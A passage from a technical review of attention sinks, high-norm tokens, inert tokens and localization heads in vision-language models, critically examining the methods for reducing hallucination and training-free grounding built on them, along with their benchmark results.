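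1. Find all sink tokens with the sink score, including the start token and other text sinks.
2. Reduce the weight of each sink by a fraction p, set to 0.6, and add up what this frees. The sum is the attention budget, Ω.
3. Divide the budget among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

The new weight of a non-sink image token j is

aⱼ′ = aⱼ + Ω · aⱼ / Σₖ aₖ

where the sum runs over all non-sink image tokens. Here is an invented head with one visual sink and two other image tokens:

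| Token | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Visual sink | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Image token A | 0.15 | +0.225 | 0.375 |
| Image token B | 0.05 | +0.075 | 0.125 |
| Other text | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The image attention mass is 0.30, and the non-sink ratio is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. That ratio is high enough for VAR to edit this head on a hallucination benchmark, but not on the other two benchmark types. The budget is 0.6 × (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.30. Token A gets three quarters of it because it had three quarters of the non-sink image attention.

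Both image tokens end up with 2.5 times their old weight, so A still has three times as much as B. If B shows the object in question and A doesn't, VAR adds more weight to the wrong patch than to the right one. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) notes the same limit for any edit that changes only a sink's score. It instead proposes shrinking the part of ordinary tokens' keys that points in the sink's direction, which changes how image and question tokens compete with each other.

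In the example, the start token supplies 0.24 of the 0.30 budget and the visual sink only 0.06. Real heads are probably similar, since the main text sink alone took between 49% and 77% of the question's attention in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, excluding Gemma-4. VAR therefore takes some attention from uninformative patches, but it mainly moves attention from text to image.

### What the gains show

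VAR improved every reported score for all six models that Kang and colleagues tested, but most of the gains are small. The table gives results for the oldest of these models and one of the newest. VQAv2 contains questions about everyday photos, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photos. MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP has trouble telling apart.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With VAR | Qwen2-VL-7B | With VAR |
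|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIRs (lower is better) | 45.0 | 43.2 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| CHAIRi (lower is better) | 14.7 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| POPE F1 | 85.90 | 86.53 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| MMVP | 3.3 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the fall in CHAIRs means that about one in 25 of the captions that had contained a hallucinated object no longer did. Even this is hard to interpret, because the results don't include caption length or recall. Kang and colleagues also chose their thresholds using a random 10% of the benchmark questions, then reported scores on the full set, including those questions. This could matter when a gain is under one point, although they found improvements across a range of thresholds.

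The results on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 difficult questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, look much better than the rest. The average score rose by about 1.7 to 2 points in all six models, from around 2.4 to above 4. But the share of answers with a hallucination fell by less than 2.1 percentage points in five of the six. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the change in hallucination rate is closer to the results on the other benchmarks.

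The gains show that attention in image-centric heads can be shifted heavily towards the image without hurting performance, and that the patches these heads already attend to most are useful more often than not. Where the attention goes also matters. When Kang and colleagues moved that attention to text tokens instead, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on POPE fell from 85.9 to 70.3.

These results don't show that visual sinks cause hallucinations. Nearly all the captions with hallucinated objects still had them after the edit, and the improvement may come from the attention taken from the start token. Zhang and colleagues tested the diagnosis directly in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B by moving only the attention on visual sinks and leaving the start token alone. Attention to the object in question rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in the first model and two to three in the second, but accuracy stayed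 flat in both. More attention to the right object therefore need not produce better answers. The test covered questions about small details in newer models, so it does not rule out a benefit for LLaVA-1.5's captions.

The same experiment helps explain why applying VAR to every head leaves LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to answer, with scores of zero on the POPE, MME and MM-Vet benchmarks. Kang and colleagues suggest that the edit damaged heads that have nothing to do with the image. But when Zhang and colleagues applied their own edit to all heads, the models still gave the same answer as before at least 89% of the time. The models differ, but another difference is that only VAR weakens the start token.

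Language models depend heavily on that token. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead had no effect. The model evidently needs these activations as constants that carry no information about the input.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the visual sinks by editing their keys. In the four models with strong sinks and no sliding window, the main text sink gained 10 to 21 percentage points of the question's attention, while the object asked about gained none. This outcome is likely because the softmax divides the freed attention among the remaining tokens in proportion to their weights. If the visual sink in the example above loses its 0.10, the start token gains 0.044 and the two image tokens gain only 0.022 between them. In a head where the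 start token has almost all the remaining weight, it gains almost all the freed attention. Visual sinks therefore seem to hold attention that would otherwise go to the start token, not to relevant patches.

Removing the sinks changed accuracy by at most three points but changed the attention maps much more. The image token with the most attention was never on the object in question before the removal, but was on it in 16% to 72% of photos afterwards, depending on the model. This matters for any method that uses attention maps to decide which part of an image is important. Zhang and colleagues built one that zooms into the most-attended region when the model becomes uncertain. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the zoomed region missed the object in 78% of cases with the original maps and in 10% with the sinks removed from the maps. Across the seven models compared with both kinds of map, removing the sinks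 raised the method's average accuracy gain from 2.9 to 4.1 points.

### Where the sinks come from

Kang and colleagues argue that vision-language models inherit visual sinks from their language models. LLaMA2-7B already had massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533 before any training on images, and these remained after the training that produced LLaVA-1.5-7B. The visual sink tokens develop them at layer 2, as the start token does.

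InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 respectively. Zhang and colleagues found that sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The shared encoder cannot explain this gap, though other differences in training could contribute.

As for why language models develop sinks at all, a common explanation resembles the one that Kobayashi and colleagues gave for BERT's separator: a head needs a token that can take its weight harmlessly when it has nothing to collect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how models such as LLaMA2-7B produce such a token:

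1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a particular direction.
2. An early feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, strongly amplifies vectors in that direction. The result is the massive activations.
3. Each later layer rescales a vector to a standard length before using it. Since a few huge entries dominate, almost everything else about the token shrinks to nothing, and its key becomes nearly the same in every prompt.
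4. Many heads learn queries that match this constant key, which gives them a default place to put their attention.

The same study trained 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch, changing one feature at a time. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of heads with a sink, and perplexity measures prediction error.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
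| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A gate that can turn each head down, depending on the input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Giving heads a gate removes most sinks, and the model predicts text just as well, which is good evidence that sinks substitute for a gate. The last row suggests that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. The table also shows that massive activations and sinks can occur separately. Other architectures may produce sinks through other mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that each component responsible for sinks in GPT-2 is absent from some other model that still has sinks.

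The sink score of Kang and colleagues can only detect sinks with massive activations, which the sinks in Gemma-4 don't have. Zhang and colleagues found a more general way to detect sinks, using their keys. They subtracted the average image key from the key of each image token and from the key of the main text sink, then measured how closely the two resulting vectors pointed in the same direction. This measure separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models with strong sinks, although in Gemma-4 some ordinary tokens ranked above the sinks.

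The direction of a visual sink's key also causes it to draw attention. At layer 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's key direction from the visual sinks' keys cut their share of the image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches received 97% of the image attention.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fan and colleagues found that the sinks' vectors are already nearly identical across different photos when they enter the language model, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. These sinks are not the same tokens as the vision encoder's own sinks. The feed-forward block of the second layer then turns their vectors to almost the same direction as the start token's. Skipping this block for the sink tokens prevented the alignment and left benchmark scores unchanged. The patches that will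 become sinks can therefore be recognized before the language model processes them, but neither study explains how or why training singles them out.

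## Whether sink tokens carry useful information

Sinks that arise inside the language model usually add little to its answers, but there is better evidence that sinks from the vision encoder hold information about the image. Researchers disagree about whether sinks are waste partly because they use the same word for different tokens.

### High-norm tokens in vision encoders

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) studied DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels or captions. Its attention maps had bright spots on plain background. The tokens at those spots, about 2% of all tokens, had output vectors about ten times as long as the others. These long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, only in the three largest model sizes and only after a third of training. The tokens sat on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, so the encoder could discard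 what those patches showed without losing much.

To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on the output vectors of single tokens:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy, ordinary token | Accuracy, high-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet category of the photo | 65.8% | 69.0% |
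| Type of aircraft in the photo | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car in the photo | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A high-norm token holds less information about its own patch than an ordinary token does, and usually much more about the whole photo, although the gap on ImageNet is small. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large encoders reuse redundant patches to store global information. When they trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch, the high-norm patches disappeared. With registers, an object-discovery algorithm that needs clean patch features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on Pascal VOC 2007 when it used DINOv2, but did slightly worse when it used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Most encoders discard the registers at the end, but *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model for sequences of images, keeps them, and they proved useful in later tasks.

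*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) got a similar effect without retraining. It found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP appear to drive the high norms. Copying these neurons' activations to another position can move the high-norm tokens anywhere, including to an extra blank token outside the image. Moving them to that extra token left ImageNet accuracy unchanged, whereas switching the neurons off lowered it by about 20%. The encoder therefore depends on having high-norm tokens, but they don't have to be in the image.

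Another of their experiments shows that a patch loses its own content when it becomes a high-norm token. When photos had a misleading word written over an object, CLIP chose the word instead of the object 50.5% of the time. The rate fell to 7.5% when they moved the high-norm tokens onto the writing.

### Encoder sinks inside the language model

LLaVA-1.5 passes CLIP's patch tokens to the language model, including the high-norm ones, known as encoder sinks. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced these sinks through the projector in *To Sink or Not to Sink*. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most encoder tokens have a norm below 60, but three to five per image exceed 100. While the model answers, each encoder sink receives 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for a sink that arises inside the language model and 0.15% for any other image token. The encoder sinks' total share is still small because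 there are so few of them. Four would together receive about a twentieth as much attention as the other 570 or so image tokens combined.

The two kinds of sink have massive activations in different dimensions. Encoder sinks have them in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, while the other kind has them in 1415 and 2533. The encoder sinks' massive activations appear only after training on images. Luo and colleagues followed a smaller model through training and found that no dimension stood out while only the projector was being trained, but a few did soon after the language model began training too.

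Kang and colleagues' sink score checks only dimensions 1415 and 2533, so it should miss most encoder sinks. Their redistribution method, VAR, would then treat a missed encoder sink as a non-sink token and, because of its higher weight, give it about seven times as much of the redistributed attention as an ordinary patch. If encoder sinks are useful, some of VAR's gains could come from strengthening them. This follows from the definitions in the two papers, but neither paper tested it.

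Luo and colleagues also used probes. For each COCO photo, they averaged the encoder sinks into one vector and five random other tokens into another. They trained on 4,000 examples and tested on 1,000. The results for CLIP were:

| What the probe predicts | Chance | Five other tokens | Encoder sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object category, out of ten | 10% | 51.2% | 86.5% |
| Brightness level, out of four | 25% | 36.1% | 65.3% |
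| Number of objects, one to four | 25% | 44.7% | 55.5% |
| Quadrant that contains the object | 25% | 29.5% | 31.0% |

The sink tokens carry a lot of information about what is in the photo and how bright the photo is, but almost none about where the object is. The comparison on object category is somewhat unfair to the other tokens, because five random patches may all miss the object. A fairer comparison would also include tokens on the object.

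A probe can find information that the language model cannot use. To test what the model can interpret, Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through it while blocking attention to them, so that they could not exchange information, and decoded each one into words at the end. In 300 photos of cats, the encoder sinks often decoded to words related to cats, while other tokens did so far less. The language model can evidently interpret at least some of the summary.

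### Questions that benefit from a summary

A summary of the scene should help with some questions more than others. To test this, Luo and colleagues took 600 questions from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much each question depended on the whole scene. They then gave LLaVA-1.5-7B either the encoder sinks alone or all the other image tokens. With the sinks alone, the model did well on the questions they labeled global. Removing the sinks improved its performance on the questions they labeled local, which asked about details in complex images.

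But the global group consists of questions about simple images, whether or not the question concerns the whole scene. A few tokens may be enough for a simple diagram because it contains little detail, or because the question can be answered largely from its own wording. A test without the image would show how much the sinks contribute.

Luo and colleagues also tried to make better use of the sinks. Their simplest method moves the encoder sinks to the front of the image sequence, so that the image tokens that follow can read the summary. In four models, scores on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with figures, rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The average over four general benchmarks rose by less than half a point in each model.

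Their second method, DIYSink, requires training. It has two projectors, or connectors, one for the encoder sinks and one for the other tokens, because a single projector may handle such different vectors badly. They first train each connector on its own kind of token, then fine-tune both together with the language model. When a question arrives, DIYSink chooses which tokens to use in one of two ways:

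- The model first judges whether the image is simple and whether the question is about the whole scene. If both are true, it uses only the sinks. For a detailed question about a complex photo, it uses only the other tokens, and in all remaining cases it uses both.
- A small network reads the question and calculates one weight for the sinks and one for the other tokens.

These are the results with the small network:

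| Model | General average, standard | General average, DIYSink | MathVista, standard | MathVista, DIYSink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-0.5B | 48.34 | 49.13 | 24.3 | 25.2 |
| TinyLLaVA-3.1B with Phi-2 | 48.55 | 54.34 | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| LLaVA-7B | 56.55 | 56.59 | 26.0 | 26.6 |

The only large gain is in the 3.1-billion-parameter model, whose baseline looks too weak. The standard version scored 51.1 on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photos, seven points below the standard model with half a billion parameters. The choice of tokens also seems to matter little in this model, since the two connectors alone raised its MME score from 1,455 to 1,679, and adding the small network raised it only to 1,682. Separate connectors may help because the two kinds of token need different treatment, or because two connectors have more parameters than one.

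*PAINT* (Arif, Dip and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar distinction to hallucination. It uses CLIP's class token, an extra token that represents the whole image, to select two sets of patches. "Local tokens" are the patches the class token attends to most in the first layer, where it attends to visual details. "Summary tokens" are the patches it attends to most in the last layer. PAINT increases the language model's attention to both sets, using a different factor for each. In LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 46.2 to 17.6 and CHAIRi from 13.8 to 4.0.

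The captions' F1 score, which accounts for omitted objects, also fell from 75.9 to 71.8, although the captions were nearly twice as long as those from weaker settings of the method. More text with fewer correct objects may mean that the model repeated itself. The change was also abrupt. Lower settings had almost no effect, and settings just above the chosen one produced no usable output. PAINT's best setting takes the top quarter of patches for each set, or 144 summary tokens, so its effect provides little evidence about the three to five encoder sinks.

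### Dense attention in the first two layers

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* that more visual sinks go with fewer hallucinations, which seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. But they define a sink differently. They count an image token as a sink if its average attention weight in a head exceeds a threshold, 0.0015 in their main analysis. This is about the weight each token would get if a head spread its attention evenly over 650 tokens. They call a head dense if at least 15% of the image tokens pass the threshold, or at least 87 tokens in LLaVA-1.5. A dense head therefore attends to much of the image, whereas Kang and colleagues' sinks are a few patches that receive most of the weight.

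Most dense heads are in the first two layers. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 COCO photos and found that more heads in these layers were dense when the model wrote a correct word than when it wrote a hallucinated one. Word position could explain this difference. Hallucinations are more common late in a caption, and by then the longer text has also reduced the average attention weight on each image token.

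The editing experiment is more informative. For each word, Zhang and colleagues find the densest head in layer 2 and copy its attention weights to all the other heads in that layer. Each head keeps its own value matrix, so the heads attend to the same tokens but extract different information from them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 47.0 to 36.4 and CHAIRi from 13.8 to 9.9. The first version of the paper, *Seeing Clearly by Layer Two* (2024), reports that recall fell only from 76.6 to 74.9 and that captions became slightly longer, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

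It also shows that the edit did not improve POPE. The later version lists a rise in F1 from 84.9 to 85.7, but the 84.9 comes from beam search, a different way of generating text. With the method used for the CHAIR baseline, the unedited model already scored 85.7.

The edit's effect depends heavily on the layer. With the same threshold, CHAIRs was 41.8 with the edit in layer 1, 36.4 in layer 2 and 46.8 in layer 3, where the edit had practically no effect. The edit reduced CHAIRs in all nine models tested, but by very different amounts. The score fell from 45.8 to 32.4 in InternVL, from 25.0 to 23.1 in Qwen2-VL and from 45.6 to 44.6 in Qwen-VL-Chat.

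The dense attention in the first two layers comes before language-model sinks take effect, so it can be useful even if the sinks are not. Its usefulness is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that early-layer heads in LLaVA models hardly matter for naming an object. Long captions may depend on these layers more than one-word answers do. Replacing a whole layer's attention is also a much larger change than blocking some of its heads.

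### Inert tokens

*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) makes the strongest recent case that some highly attended tokens are useless. It applies the logit lens to every image token at every layer, which gives each token a sequence of decoded words. In a photo of a man with a phone, a useful token decodes to nonsense in early layers and to "phone" after layer 20. Some highly attended background tokens instead decode to the fragment "kwiet" in layer after layer. The paper calls these inert tokens.

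They identify these tokens in four steps, using 500 COCO photos:

1. For each image token, find the word that appears most often in its sequence. This is the token's anchor.
2. Calculate a score for the token by multiplying three quantities: the anchor's share of the sequence, how common that anchor is across all image tokens, and how much attention the token receives during the first ten generated words. The last two are on a logarithmic scale.
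3. Average the scores of all tokens with the same anchor. Anchors with unusually high averages form a list of "hijacking" words.
4. For each token, calculate the share of its sequence that consists of listed words. Tokens above a threshold are inert. Among highly attended tokens these shares form two separate groups, and the threshold lies between them.

For example, a token that decodes to listed words in 24 of 32 layers has a share of 0.75. Only about 1% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B are inert, but three quarters of those are among the 5% that receive the most attention. This overlap is partly a result of how the list is made, because attention helps determine which words are on it.

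Chen and colleagues use two ratios to describe how a head treats inert tokens:

HAR = attention on inert tokens / attention on all image tokens

NHAR = attention on image tokens that are not inert

HAR stands for hijacked attention ratio and NHAR for non-hijacked visual attention ratio. Despite its name, NHAR is an amount, since it is not divided by anything. The invented head from the dog photo gave the image 0.25 of its attention, including 0.15 to one patch of lawn. If that patch is inert, the head's HAR is 0.60 and its NHAR is 0.10. A head that gives the image only 0.04 of its attention, none of it to inert tokens, has the best possible HAR, 0, but an NHAR of 0.04. The first head therefore scores better on NHAR, even though it puts most of its image attention on the lawn.

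Hallucinated words had a higher HAR than real ones in the 300 heads with the most image attention, and a lower NHAR in the 450 heads with the highest NHAR. The lower NHAR may be unrelated to inert tokens, because NHAR also falls when a head attends less to the image, as tends to happen late in a caption. HAR is better evidence because it compares image tokens only with each other. But the correlation doesn't show that attention to inert tokens causes hallucination, since attention may go to them because the model finds no matching object.

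### What the edit changes

Chen and colleagues' method, HAVAE, selects the 450 heads with the highest average NHAR on real objects, out of 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In each of these heads, it raises the weight aⱼ on every image token j:

aⱼ′ = aⱼ + α · āⱼ

Here āⱼ is the average weight on token j over all heads in the layer, and α is 0.6 for captions. The formula covers inert tokens too, so HAVAE also increases attention to them. It uses the idea of inert tokens only to choose the heads. The table shows caption results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It includes PAI, an earlier method that boosts all image tokens equally and discounts what the model would write from the text alone.

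| Version | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Caption F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.2 | 14.2 | 76.4 |
| PAI | 23.8 | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| HAVAE, heads chosen by total image attention | 7.8 | 4.4 | 65.8 |
| HAVAE | 18.2 | 3.8 | 76.7 |
| HAVAE with a strong penalty on inert tokens | 19.2 | 4.7 | 76.9 |

CHAIRs fell from 48.2 to 18.2, and the stable F1 score rules out a collapse in what the captions cover. Coverage probably shrank a little. If precision is one minus CHAIRi, the F1 scores imply that recall fell from about 69% to 64%. In one of the paper's examples, the caption shrinks from 79 words to 48. But shorter captions alone are unlikely to explain why CHAIRi fell by nearly three quarters.

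PAI achieves most of the same reduction without identifying any inert tokens. Identifying them helps most clearly with choosing heads. When heads are chosen by total image attention instead, hallucinations become even rarer, but the F1 score drops by 11 points, so the captions must omit many real objects. Excluding inert tokens from the count seems to select heads whose attention to the image can be increased without this drop.

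The last row tests the hijacking explanation more directly. If inert tokens caused hallucinations by taking attention, reducing that attention should reduce hallucinations. None of the four penalties that Chen and colleagues tried lowered CHAIRs or CHAIRi. The largest increase in CHAIRs was two points, or ten captions out of 500, so although Chen and colleagues describe the effect as harmful, it is safer to conclude that taking attention from inert tokens made no useful difference once the selected heads had been strengthened.

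The gains from HAVAE also vary between models. In Shikra, CHAIRs fell from 56.8 to 15.8, but F1 dropped by nearly four points. In the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, CHAIRs fell only from 27.6 to 22.8, and F1 almost didn't change.

### How far the findings can be reconciled

The studies count very different sets of tokens, as these figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B show:

| Token | How researchers identify it | Number per image |
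|---|---|---|
| Encoder sink | Vector longer than 100 in the vision encoder | 3 to 5 |
| Inert token | Decodes to listed words across the layers | About 6 |
| Sink in a dense head | Average weight above 0.0015 | At least 87 |
| Summary token in PAINT | High class-token attention in the encoder's last layer | 144 |

Inert tokens resemble the language-model sinks that Kang and colleagues described. Chen and colleagues report in their appendix that about 79% of both kinds lie in the background, compared with 69% of random tokens. Masking either kind hardly changed POPE scores. But 43% of inert tokens lack the massive activations used to identify sinks. In the photo with the phone, five background tokens drew persistent attention, and two of them had no massive activation in dimensions 1415 and 2533.

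Chen and colleagues argue that their method is a better detector than massive activations. They tested both on finding the tokens that stayed among the ten most attended during each of the first five generated words, and their method was more accurate. That test favours their method because it already uses attention during the first ten words to build its list.

The inert tokens without massive activations in those two dimensions could be encoder sinks, which have massive activations in other dimensions. Encoder sinks decode to words such as "cat", whereas inert tokens decode to fragments such as "kwiet", but the decoding methods were different. Luo and colleagues isolated the tokens and read only the final output, while Chen and colleagues read every layer during normal processing. Measuring the length of inert tokens' vectors in the vision encoder would show whether the two sets overlap.

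Jiang and colleagues' results pose a more serious problem for the claim that encoder sinks are important. They moved the high-norm tokens in the encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B to an extra token and did not pass that token to the language model. The average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The MathVista score rose from 40.9 to 41.3, though it should have fallen if the model depended on the summary. Ignoring the sinks also didn't improve text reading, as it should have if they interfered with details. The OCRBench score went from 41.6 to 41.3.

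The model may lose nothing because ordinary tokens also carry information about the whole photo, as both sets of probes show. Encoder sinks may therefore be sufficient for some simple questions without being necessary for them. This redundancy does not explain why removing the sinks helped with local questions in one experiment and not in the other. The experiments used different models, benchmarks and interventions. Luo and colleagues removed the sink tokens, whereas Jiang and colleagues kept every patch but stopped patches from becoming sinks, which may also have restored some of their local content.

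The effect of sinks on long captions is also unsettled. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TokenPenalty* that tokens with massive activations help a model keep track of context, so taking attention from them helps with short answers but damages captions. Their evidence is that VAR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs from 51.0 to 52.4. But in the same comparison CHAIRi fell from 15.2 to 14.5 and recall rose from 75.2 to 79.1, so a smaller share of object mentions was wrong and the captions named more of the real objects. Kang and colleagues had found a small fall in CHAIRs with the same method. Neither result shows that captions need these sinks or that sinks are a major cause of caption errors.

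## Localization heads: the few heads whose attention marks the referred object

Some heads direct most of their image attention to sinks, but a few attend to whichever object the text describes. Kang and colleagues named these localization heads in March 2025, in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*. The paper is about visual grounding, the task of finding the part of an image that a description refers to. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention maps averaged over many heads look like noise, while the individual maps of L14 H24 and L14 H13 outline the described object in many photos.

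Averaging hides such heads because there are so few. If three of the model's 1,024 heads give a patch on a dog a weight of 0.05 and the others give it none, the patch's average weight is 0.00015. A sink patch that gets the same weight from half of the heads averages 0.025, about 170 times as much. The same problem arises in *Trifuse* (2026), a method for finding buttons and other elements in screenshots. One example shows the maps of all 16 heads in a layer, and only a few line up with the right element.

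### Selecting the heads

The selection requires photos paired with descriptions, but no boxes or outlines. Kang and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs at random from the RefCOCO training set and read each head's attention at the last text token, often just a full stop. They left out the first two layers, which tend to behave differently from the rest. The procedure has three steps:

1. Discard heads whose image attention mass is below a threshold. Most heads have a low average mass, and the threshold is the point where the curve of sorted averages bends most sharply. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it is 0.24.
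2. For each pair, calculate the spatial entropy of the remaining heads' maps and pick the ten heads with the lowest values.
3. Count how often each head is among those ten. This share of the 1,000 pairs is the head's selection frequency, and it determines the final ranking.

L14 H24 ranks first in LLaVA-1.5-7B, followed by L14 H13.

Spatial entropy measures how far a head's attention breaks up into separate clusters. A patch counts as active if its weight is above the map's average, and active patches that touch, even at a corner, form a cluster. The entropy is

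H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the number of patches in cluster i divided by the number of active patches.

The invented head from the dog photo can serve as an example. Its image attention mass is 0.25, just above the threshold. The average image patch has a weight of 0.25/576, or about 0.0004. Only the lawn patch, at 0.15, and the nine dog patches, at 0.01 each, are above that. If the dog patches adjoin each other, the map has clusters of sizes 9 and 1:

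H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

Five clusters of equal size would give ln 5, or 1.61, and a single cluster gives 0. On a 24-by-24 grid the value can reach ln 144, or about 4.97, because at most 144 patches can be active without any two touching. (Kang and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, which does not fit their formula.)

The formula does not measure what a cluster covers, so a compact cluster in the wrong place also scores 0. If the invented head put its whole 0.25 on the lawn patch, its entropy would improve from 0.33 to 0, although it would no longer attend to the dog. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) objects that a visual sink can produce attention that is both strong and concentrated. Counting over 1,000 photos does not rule this out, since a head that attends to a sink may do so in every photo.

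Kang and colleagues tested whether the selected heads attend to the right place by computing each head's average IoU over 1,000 pairs. Heads with a higher selection frequency tended to have a higher IoU, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. This is good evidence that the ranking works for the heads it covers, but the correlation includes only heads with a selection frequency of at least 1%, so it doesn't measure how many good heads the procedure misses. The top three heads stayed the same under other plausible thresholds and when the researchers picked from one to 14 heads per pair instead of ten.

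### From three heads to a box

To locate an object in a new photo, Kang and colleagues combine the maps of the three highest-ranked heads:

1. Smooth each map by blending every patch's weight with those of its neighbours.
2. Add the three maps together and keep the patches above the average.
3. Draw the tightest convex shape around each group of patches and keep the largest shape.
4. Take the smallest rectangle that contains it. This is the predicted box.

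If the task calls for an outline, they give the box to SAM, a separate segmentation model, which traces the object inside it.

The table shows the percentage of boxes with an IoU above 0.5 on the validation sets. Descriptions in RefCOCOg average 8.4 words, compared with about 3.6 in the other two sets. GroundVLP is the best earlier method that requires no training for the task. Shikra and CogVLM are vision-language models trained to output boxes.

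| System | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, three heads | 73.2 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Shikra-7B | 87.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| CogVLM-17B | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |

Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B come within two points of Shikra-7B on all three sets. They also do about as well as LISA-7B, a trained system, on descriptions that require some reasoning, such as "the container used for drinking, located next to the plate". The scores for the resulting outlines were 48.7 and 48.8.

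The method needs no extra training, but the models may have already learned the task. *SAM 3* (2025) notes that nearly all multimodal language models have trained on boxes from the RefCOCO datasets. Kang and colleagues also think that earlier training on box coordinates probably gave the models some of their knowledge of location. Such training may partly explain the method's lead of more than 20 points over GroundVLP on RefCOCO.

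The choice of heads matters a great deal. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B on RefCOCO with different ways of choosing three heads:

| Measure used to choose | Same heads for all photos | New choice for each photo |
|---|---|---|
| Image attention mass only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

Neither measure works well alone. Even with both, choosing new heads for each photo loses 20 points, perhaps because some heads' attention forms a compact cluster in the wrong place on a given photo. It is safer to choose heads that do well across many photos. The number of heads matters less, up to a point. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the outline score was 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three and 65.4 with five.

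Three heads may not be enough in small models. F-LMM, an earlier method, trains a small network to produce outlines from the attention maps of all heads. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it scored 75.2, only a point more than the three heads, but with DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, it scored 75.0 and the three heads scored 56.3. What the trained network learned may explain part of that gap, but the small model's attention maps together contain much more information about location than the top three alone.

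The maps are also coarse. If an object covers 2 by 2 patches and the box is one patch too wide and one too tall, the IoU is 4/9, or 0.44, and the box counts as wrong. The same error on an object of 6 by 6 patches gives 36/49, or 0.73. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) found attention maps too coarse for precise outlines but good enough to guide SAM's successor, SAM 2, so most of the detail in the outlines comes from the segmentation model. The paper's method outperformed localization heads on videos, especially when the question required reasoning. The paper attributes the weaker results of localization heads to the rule-based way they are chosen.

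The maps can also help explain a model's mistakes. Given a row of bananas and the description "third from right", LLaVA-1.5-13B failed to pick out the correct one. Its head L15 H39 attended to both the third and the fourth banana. The model had evidently found the right kind of object and roughly the right position, but did not single one out.

### Reading a location and using it

These results show that a researcher can read an object's location from a few heads, but not that the model uses those heads to answer. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) criticizes the analysis because it examines only the shape of the attention and does not test what happens when the heads are removed.

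A comparison by Kang and colleagues suggests that the model makes poor use of this information. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to write the box coordinates as text, only 2.9% of its answers on RefCOCOg were correct, compared with 82.3% of the boxes from its localization heads. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 5.3% and 84.3%. Kang and colleagues suggest that localization heads may support ordinary text generation only indirectly.

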